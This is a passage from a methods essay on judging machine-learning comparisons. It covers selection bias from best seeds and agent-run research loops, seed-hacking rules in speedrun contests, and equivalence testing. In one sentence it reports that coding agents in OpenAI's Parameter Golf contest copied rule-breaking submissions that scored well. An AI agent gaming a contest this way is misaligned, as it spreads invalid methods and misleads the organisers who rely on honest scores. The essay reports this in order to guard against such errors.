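| 20 | 1.87 | 1.08 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.45 | 0.79 |
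| 700 | 3.14 | 1.81 | 0.99 |

The winner's measured gain is also too large when some variants really are better. If the true gains of 20 variants have mean zero and standard deviation 0.5σ, and each variant gets three runs, the winner's measured gain averages 1.43σ but its true gain averages 0.61σ (derived). Selection also favours unstable variants, because a larger s raises the expected maximum in the formula.

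### Best seeds, uneven tuning and early stopping

Reporting the best seed is the simplest way to make this error. Even when two methods are equally good, the best of three seeds from one of them is on average 0.85σ above their shared true mean, and the best of ten is 1.54σ above it (derived). Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier with 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23, and single runs ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard notes that computer-vision researchers widely treated a gap of that size as significant. With 50 seeds on the much larger ImageNet, the best and worst runs differed by about half a point, even though all runs of a model started from the same pretrained weights.

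More importantly, Picard argues that researchers can pick a lucky seed without meaning to. They change a setting, retrain and keep the change if the score rises, which Picard calls an "implicit scan of seeds". Competing teams working on similar methods add to the scan, and reviewers then favour the highest scores.

Tuning the new method more than the baseline has the same effect. If a researcher tries 20 settings for the new method and five for the baseline, with one run each, the new method's best score is on average 0.7σ higher even if no setting matters (derived). If settings do matter, the extra trials also find better ones, and the reported improvement includes a gain from tuning. Stopping as soon as a result looks good is also a form of selection, and group sequential tests can correct for it.

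### Automated research loops

Researchers have used AI agents for this process since at least 2023, and in 2026 some agents ran hundreds or thousands of experiments in a single project. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, describes autoresearch, a system that Andrej Karpathy released in March. Over two days, an agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model's training code and found 20 changes that helped. According to Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, each experiment is one training run of exactly five minutes, and the agent commits code changes as it finds settings with lower validation loss (error on data held out from training).

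A loop that keeps every new best score would find "improvements" even if no change had any effect. The kth run would have a 1/k chance of being the best so far, so after one starting run, 700 useless changes would produce 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6 "improvements". The final score would appear about 3.1σ better than the true one (derived). Karpathy's agent found 20 changes, so luck alone probably doesn't explain them. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. This is good evidence that the changes help as a package, because they weren't chosen using the larger model, but it doesn't show that each one helps.

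The same rule also rejects real improvements. After 100 runs, the best score so far is usually a lucky one, and a change that is truly 1σ better has only about an 8% chance of beating it in a single run (derived). An agent can avoid this by rerunning its current best version before comparing anything with it.

Later research loops added checks against lucky runs. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which coding agents made about 10,000 runs on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The contest has a statistical rule to prevent "seed hacking". The best agent reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record, and an earlier result of 2,950 steps was backed by 31 runs. One agent reran a promising candidate with new seeds and logged it as a "lottery". Prime Intellect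 also found that the agents tended to add components and seldom tried removing them. A thorough round of pruning and retuning saved about 20 steps because some components in the winning recipe were harmful.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built a stricter check into an agent that develops control policies for spacecraft. The agent searches freely on single runs, but its result counts only if it passes this procedure:

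1. Run a fixed baseline configuration with several seeds (ten in both experiments) and calculate the standard deviation, which serves as the noise unit.
2. Rerun the agent's best few configurations with fresh seeds.
3. Accept a configuration only if its new mean beats the baseline mean by at least two noise units and every run meets the safety constraint.

With ten runs on each side, an equally good configuration would pass less than 0.1% of the time, but one that is truly 1σ better would pass only about 7% of the time (derived), so the test suits a search for large gains.

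On a docking task where lower scores are better, the best single run scored 0.33, but the same configuration averaged 0.61 over ten fresh seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A wider network averaged 0.38 ± 0.07, so Jain and Linares chose it instead. The agent's change to the learning rate had seemed important when they estimated the noise from a few seeds, but the effect disappeared when they measured the noise over ten.

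The check has limits. The accepted policies beat the baseline by 5.2 and 15 noise units, but the baseline was a fixed, untuned default. Jain and Linares also compared the agent with a random search over the same settings, but on the easier task the random search tried only shorter training runs than the agent's winning configuration used, and they call that result suggestive. The evaluation protocol was also fixed, so new seeds can't show whether a policy is fitted to its test cases.

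### Does the idea work, or only this version of it?

Rerunning a program with new seeds tests only that program, but researchers usually want to claim that the idea behind it works. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning and colleagues had language models write several independent programs for each of four ideas, such as filtering out weak input features, on tabular classification tasks. For each idea, they chose the program that did best on one part of the data, scored it on another, and compared it with twelve new programs written for the same idea. They did this with two coding setups, one limited to four model calls and one with a longer editing session.

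| Gain over the baseline, in accuracy points | Limited setup | Longer session |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen program, on the data used to choose it (derived) | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Same program, on new data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Selection doesn't explain all of the drop from the first row to the second, because the final programs also trained on more data. The drop from the second row to the third has a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.82 points in the limited setup and 0.05 to 1.12 in the other. Most of this drop comes from a few tasks, and the typical task drops only about 0.03 points. Running three seeds per program would have revealed little of this, since 69% to 83% of the programs scored exactly the same with all three seeds.

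The search may not be repeatable either. In a related study by some of the same researchers, *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), an agent chose experiments on two small datasets and predicted the results it hadn't measured. New agents with the same starting information and real experimental feedback reached the original score in 9 of 30 attempts on one dataset and 16 of 30 on the other. The original scores were real, but one successful search is weak evidence of how often the process would succeed.

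### Measuring how much improvement appears from nothing

One way to check a selection procedure is to apply it to something that cannot have improved. *Phantom Gains* does this for language models that train on their own output, by putting an untrained copy of the model through the same evaluation as the trained ones. Any gain the untrained copy shows is false. When it answered each of 200 maths problems once in each of two evaluations, it seemed to learn six problems and forget nine. Another published measure counts problems that a model never solved in 128 tries before training but solved at least once afterwards. By that measure, the untrained copy "learned" 7 of 25 problems.

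Each of those seven was a single correct answer in 128 tries, so requiring two correct answers removed all of them in that one comparison. Over 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the stricter rule still produced a false gain for 5.8% of the unsolved problems. Choosing a threshold because it removes the false gains in one sample is also a kind of selection.

*Phantom Gains* replaced the threshold with an exact test for each problem against all of the untrained model's pooled evaluations. This required no extra experiments, because the untrained model had already been evaluated once for each training method studied. The same idea would work for a research loop, by giving the agent a set of changes that do nothing, such as renamed variables with new seeds, and recording the gain that the loop reports.

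### What the speedrun communities require

Public contests must account for selection because a record is the best of many submissions. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. The rules in *modded nanogpt* require enough run logs to show, at p < 0.01, that the mean loss is at most 3.28.

In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes a record set with two classmates in May. They changed how the model's attention layers combine information, which allowed them to cut 30 training steps. Each version had ten runs on the same machine:

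| Version | Steps | Time in seconds | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 1,440 | 80.400 ± 0.105 | 3.27941 ± 0.00145 |
| Previous record with fewer steps | 1,410 | 78.760 ± 0.046 | 3.28316 ± 0.00093 |
| New record | 1,410 | 79.846 ± 0.206 | 3.27865 ± 0.00105 |

The post gives a "Welch p ≈ 0.0014" for the improvement in loss over the previous record, but that value matches a one-sample test of the new version against the 3.28 limit. Welch's test on the two versions' losses gives t = 1.34 and p = 0.20, so the data don't show that the new version has a lower loss. The record is still sound, because the rules require only a loss below the limit and a faster time, and the time saving is clear (t = 7.6, all derived).

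The team had tried a couple of dozen ideas before this one. If 24 of them could each have passed, a Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value from 0.0014 to 0.034, which is above the contest's limit for p. But the team later ran the finished version 11 more times on a different machine and got a loss of 3.27890 ± 0.00118, which gives p = 0.006 against the contest's loss limit (derived). This p-value needs no correction because the team had chosen the version before these runs.

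OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest asked for the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes and trains in ten minutes. Its checklist, *record submissions*, requires an improvement of at least 0.005 nats (a unit of loss) over the current record, with evidence at p < 0.01. According to Runpod's *OpenAI's Parameter Golf*, averaging three runs is typically sufficient. But if the current record is treated as a fixed number, three runs reach p < 0.01 only when their mean improvement exceeds the required 0.005 nats by 4.0 sample standard deviations (derived). CodeSOTA's *SP8192 + Muon 0.97 + Legal Score-First TTT* (2026) lists an accepted record whose three seeds gave p = 0.020.

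A limit of 0.01 is also too lenient for a contest of this size. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions, most from people who used coding agents. If 2,000 submissions had true gains exactly at the required margin, about 20 would pass by luck (derived). The organisers protected the record leaderboard better by reproducing every entry on it themselves. They also found that agents sometimes copied rule-breaking submissions that scored unusually well, so selecting by score helped invalid methods spread as well as lucky ones.

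### How many published wins are doubtful

Published papers rarely have an organiser who reruns the experiments, so auditors have to work from the reported numbers. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that the method reported as better is truly no better. It exceeded 5% in 86% of papers on classifying medical images and 53% of papers on segmentation (outlining structures such as tumours). The evidence in those papers falls short of a common standard, but their claims could still be true.

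Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, point out that this model covers only the uncertainty from a limited test set. They add the variation between training seeds. For segmentation, if δ is the standard deviation between seeds, the standard error of the gap becomes:

√(SE² + δ_A² + δ_B²)

SE is the standard error from the test set alone. It shrinks as the test set grows, but the δ terms don't. With δ = 1 point for both methods, a lead must be at least 2.3 points to bring the probability of a false claim below 5%, even with unlimited test data. With 100 test images and typical values for the other quantities, including these δ terms raises the required lead from 2.7 to 3.5 points (derived). Sanchez and colleagues conclude that leads of about 1 point are highly likely to be false claims at any test-set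 size, and that a lead must exceed 3 points to be confident in it.

These thresholds apply to methods trained once. With three runs each, the minimum of 2.3 points falls to 1.3 (derived). Sanchez and colleagues also warn that their δ comes from studies with small test sets and may be too large for bigger ones. However, neither audit accounts for the fact that researchers usually chose the winning version after trying others, so the true share of doubtful claims may be higher.

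### Confirm the winner with new runs

Researchers can fix this by keeping the search separate from the test. They can search however they like, but should then freeze the winner's code and settings, run both the winner and the baseline with new seeds, and judge the result from those runs alone. If the winner actually performs the same as the baseline, a 5% two-sided test then has a 2.5% chance of declaring it better, whether the search tried 20 variants or 700.

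This takes less compute than correcting for the search. Suppose one of 20 variants is truly 2σ better and the other 19 are no better than the baseline. Here are two ways to spend about 60 runs:

| Plan | Chance of finding the better variant |
|---|---|
| Three runs of every variant and of the baseline, with a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests | about 5%, or 23% if all variants share one estimate of σ |
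| Two runs of every variant, then ten new runs each of the winner and the baseline | about 80% |

All three percentages are derived. The second plan works better because it uses a third of its runs for the only comparison that matters. Most of its failures come from the first stage, where comparing two runs per variant identifies the better one 81% of the time.

Three details affect whether the confirmation is valid:

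- The baseline needs new runs too, because unlucky baseline runs may be the reason the winner looked good.
- The old runs must stay out of the average. If the winner of 20 equal variants gets three new runs and the researcher pools them with the original three, the mean is still 0.54σ too high (derived).
- New seeds remove only the luck that comes from seeds. If the search used the test questions to choose the winner, the confirmation needs new questions, and a claim about the idea needs a fresh implementation.

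If the winner fails, testing the runner-up adds another 2.5% chance of a win by luck. A researcher who wants more than one finalist should choose the number before the confirmation starts and divide the 5% among them.

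## Wording the verdict

Calling a comparison a win, a loss or a tie hides how much the data leave open. Four other verdicts say more, and you can read them from the interval for the difference between the two methods. They require a number chosen before seeing results, the **equivalence margin**, which is the largest difference you are willing to treat as no difference. In this table, the difference is the new method's score minus the baseline's, and higher scores are better:

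| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Better | The whole 95% interval lies above zero |
| Worse | The whole 95% interval lies below zero |
| Equivalent | The whole 90% interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin |
| Undecided | None of the above |

A new method can be better than the baseline by too little to matter, as when the 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.1 to 0.4 points and the margin is 1 point. The paper should then state both facts.

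### Why overlapping bars mean "undecided"

Suppose two methods have three runs each and the same standard deviation s, and their ± s bars just touch. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from −0.3 s to 4.3 s. Even if the two means are identical, it runs from −2.3 s to 2.3 s (derived). Both intervals include zero as well as a large lead for one method, so calling the result a tie overstates the evidence.

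Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing to distinguish a true lack of difference from data too few or too noisy to show one. An ordinary test can't do this because, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a conventional p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it.

The wording "no difference" also misdescribes the sample. *There was no difference (p = 0.079)* points out that if the two sample means had been equal, the p-value would have been 1. However, the note mistakes the p-value of 0.079 for the probability that the observed difference is a false positive.

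A small measured difference isn't enough to call a tie either. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much the wording of instructions affects language models that grade answers. On one of its tasks, 6 of 20 measured effects fell inside the range the paper treats as negligible, but 13 of the 20 measurements were too imprecise to detect an effect of the size measured.

### Two one-sided tests

To claim equivalence, you have to reject the hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as the margin. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), which *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) credits to Schuirmann (1987). One test checks whether the true difference is above minus the margin, and the other checks whether it is below the margin.

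The breadth-first search row of CLRS-30 gives an example. The MPNN scored 99.89 ± 0.05 and the PGN 99.63 ± 0.29, presumably over three runs each. With a margin of 1 point, chosen here only for illustration, the calculation is:

1. Calculate the gap, 0.26, and its standard error, 0.170, with 2.12 degrees of freedom, as in Welch's test.
2. Test against the lower margin: t = (0.26 + 1)/0.170 = 7.4.
3. Test against the upper margin: t = (1 − 0.26)/0.170 = 4.4.
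4. Compare both with the one-sided 5% threshold, which is 2.8 here. Both exceed it, so the designs are equivalent within 1 point (derived).

You get the same answer by checking whether the 90% interval, −0.22 to 0.74, lies inside ±1. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because each test has a 5% error rate. The true difference can't lie beyond both margins at once, so the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence stays at or below 5%.

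Three runs were enough here because the scores vary little compared with a 1-point margin, but scores usually vary more. With three runs of each method, equal spreads and an observed difference of exactly zero, the 90% interval extends 2.13 × s√(2/3) = 1.74 s either side of zero, so the margin must exceed 1.74 s. The observed difference is rarely zero, so in practice the margin must be larger. Two truly equal methods have an 80% chance of passing with three runs each only if the margin is at least about 2.9σ. With a margin of 1σ, they pass 3% of the time, and an 80% chance requires 18 runs of each method. With a margin of 0.5σ, it requires about 70 runs of each method (all derived).

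A pilot by Afrin and Shihab shows how to word such a result. Training on examples the judges disagreed on gave a gain of 0.023 over three paired seeds, and they call the interval "too wide to establish either a reliable improvement or practical equivalence". They note that to claim equivalence, they would have needed to declare a smallest effect of interest beforehand and choose the seed count by power analysis. The 90% interval runs from −0.008 to 0.055 (derived), so only a margin above 0.055, more than twice the measured gain, would have allowed a claim of equivalence.

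The interval must also include the variation from retraining. Medical statisticians have equivalence tests for two fixed diagnostic procedures applied to the same patients, but retraining a machine-learning model changes its scoring rule, as the *Equivalence testing* paper notes.

### Choosing a margin that means something

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the equivalence margin in advance from the smallest effect size of interest. The choice of margin can change the verdict. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compares ways of routing text to the sub-networks of a language model, five of ten pairs of designs are equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten are equivalent with a margin of 0.03 or 0.05.

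The same paper treats one router as truly different, with a loss 0.033 below that of the best other design (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041). This router would pass as equivalent at a margin of 0.05 (derived), so that margin is too wide. The narrowest margin is too narrow, since retraining one design with only the seed changed shifted its loss by 0.013.

A margin is easier to defend if it comes from something outside the comparison. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) tests whether two kinds of probe, small models that read information out of a language model's internal activity, perform equally well on ten language models. Its margin is 0.03, twice the 0.015 tolerance for differences among the best three layers. The paper first averages over seeds within each language model, so each language model counts once.

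If the margin was chosen after some results were seen, the paper should say so. *JudgeSense* treats changes below 0.02 as not practically meaningful and states that it set this threshold after seeing the first judge's results. Readers can then discount the threshold or try another.

The margin also shows whether a real gain is large enough to matter, which statistical significance does not. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* warns that with enough seeds any non-zero difference becomes significant. It gives the example of a reviewer objecting to a paper that reports p < 0.001 for a 0.3% improvement. It recommends giving the absolute effect first, in natural units such as milliseconds, then the relative effect, and using the p-value only as support.

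The one-SD margin rule also sets a minimum gain, but implicitly, and the noise determines its size. An explicit margin of 1 point would change two of the rule's CLRS-30 verdicts on the MPNN and the PGN. The "win" on breadth-first search would become "equivalent", and the "tie" on Prim's algorithm would become "undecided" because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −13 to 24 points (derived). A 1-point margin is still questionable near 100%, where it would treat error rates of 0.1% and 1% as equivalent. For scores this high, a margin on the error rate makes more sense.

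Bouthillier and colleagues propose counting a method as meaningfully better if one of its runs beats a run of the baseline at least 75% of the time, which corresponds to a true lead of 0.95σ (derived). They calculate that detecting this lead takes 29 runs, with a 5% risk of missing it. The 75% threshold reflects the typical size of published improvements, so it is a reasonable default when nobody can say how many points matter. But a noisier pair of methods needs a larger lead in points to meet it, and a user who cares about average accuracy should state the minimum in points instead.

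### A decision table

The next table gives the derived thresholds for each verdict. Here s is the pooled standard deviation of two methods with similar spreads, and s_d is the standard deviation of the differences between paired runs. If the spreads differ a lot, a Welch interval is needed instead.

| Runs per method | Better or worse, independent runs: gap above | Better or worse, paired runs: mean difference above | Equivalent, independent runs: margin above the gap plus | Equivalent, paired runs: margin above the mean difference plus |
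|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.27 s | 2.48 s_d | 1.74 s | 1.69 s_d |
| 5 | 1.46 s | 1.24 s_d | 1.18 s | 0.95 s_d |
| 10 | 0.94 s | 0.72 s_d | 0.78 s | 0.58 s_d |
| Any number, if these runs also picked the winner from several variants | new runs needed | new runs needed | new runs needed | new runs needed |

If a gap meets neither threshold, the verdict is "undecided". Evaluators should decide whether to use the paired columns before seeing the scores. In the last row, the verdict stays "undecided" until confirmation runs with new seeds are finished.

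### A clear entry

In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) train language models to solve maths problems by rewarding correct answers. Their method, VEPO, takes a common training algorithm, GRPO, and adds a bonus for spreading probability over several correct solutions. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, VEPO averaged 50.6 ± 0.60 over six benchmarks and GRPO averaged 48.4 ± 0.46, where ± is the standard deviation over three seeds.

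The gap of 2.2 points is 4.1 pooled standard deviations, well above the 2.27 that three runs require. Welch's interval is 1.0 to 3.4 points. The gains seed by seed were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1, which give a paired interval of 1.8 to 2.6. Selection doesn't explain the result either. Fu and colleagues tuned the strength of the bonus on separate validation data, and even if the test scores had guided a choice among the five strengths they examined, a Bonferroni correction would leave p at about 0.04 (all derived). The verdict is "better", and a model sentence is:

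> VEPO scored 2.2 points higher than GRPO on the average of six maths benchmarks (three runs each, 95% interval 1.0 to 3.4, Welch's test), and it was ahead with all three seeds.

Whether the gain justifies switching is a separate question, because VEPO's training steps take 9.8% longer. The Welch interval supports switching if a half-point gain would justify the slower training, but not if the gain must be 2 points.

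Fu and colleagues write that "three seeds support repeatability without strong seed-level significance claims". This wording is careful but slightly too modest here, because both intervals exclude zero and a larger model showed similar gains of 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points. Printing the intervals would have been more informative than the general caution.

### An undecided entry

In *Search-E1*, Liang, Ma and Chen (2026) train models to answer questions with a search engine, alternating reinforcement learning with learning from the model's own successful searches. They retrained Search-E1 and two competing methods, IG-Search and GiGPO, from the same starting model with three seeds each. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Search-E1 scored 48.1 ± 0.4 and IG-Search scored 47.8 ± 0.4.

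The gap of 0.3 points is 0.75 s, far below 2.27 s, and its 95% interval is −0.6 to 1.2. The 90% interval is −0.4 to 1.0, so the methods would count as equivalent only with a margin above 1 point (derived). If the authors had set a margin of half a point beforehand, the model sentence would be:

> Search-E1 scored 0.3 points higher than IG-Search (three runs each, 95% interval −0.6 to 1.2). These runs don't show which method is better, and they don't show that the two are within half a point of each other.

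Liang and colleagues handle this well by reporting the ranking without claiming significance. That wording also suits the comparison with GiGPO, which scored 47.1 ± 0.5. Search-E1's lead of 1.0 point counts as a win under both overlap rules, but the Welch interval runs from −0.05 to 2.05 (derived). The interval barely includes zero, so the verdict is "undecided", but rounding in the printed figures could change that. In such a case, the interval is more useful than any label.

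Hashemi and colleagues call a difference a trend if it fails their significance test but the ordering is the same across seeds, and they give its size in pooled standard deviations. The label is acceptable if the size always appears with it, because otherwise readers tend to take "trend" as a weaker form of "better".

### What to report so that others can check

A reader who disagrees with the margin or the test should be able to redo the judgement. That takes six pieces of information:

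- the score of every run, with its seed, and which runs form pairs
- whether the ± is a standard deviation or a standard error, and whether the divisor is n or n − 1
- what varied between runs and what stayed fixed
- the tuning budget of each method, including the baseline
- how many variants the authors tried, and whether the reported runs also picked the winner
- the margin or minimum gain, and when the authors set it

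The NeurIPS checklist already covers the type of error bar and the sources of variation. Reporting individual scores adds more than any other item, because readers can then pair runs, use exact tests and check for failed runs. In the VEPO example, the mean and standard deviation alone give an interval of ± 1.2 points, and using the three paired gains narrows it to ± 0.4 (derived).

If the Search-E1 figures were computed with a divisor of n instead of n − 1, the interval for its lead over IG-Search would widen to between −0.8 and 1.4 points (derived).

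Afrin and Shihab similarly list the seed-level test, the interval, the equivalence margin and any correction for multiple tests as items to report. They add that a checklist doesn't replace the actual settings and scores, which researchers should also publish, for instance in a file alongside the code.
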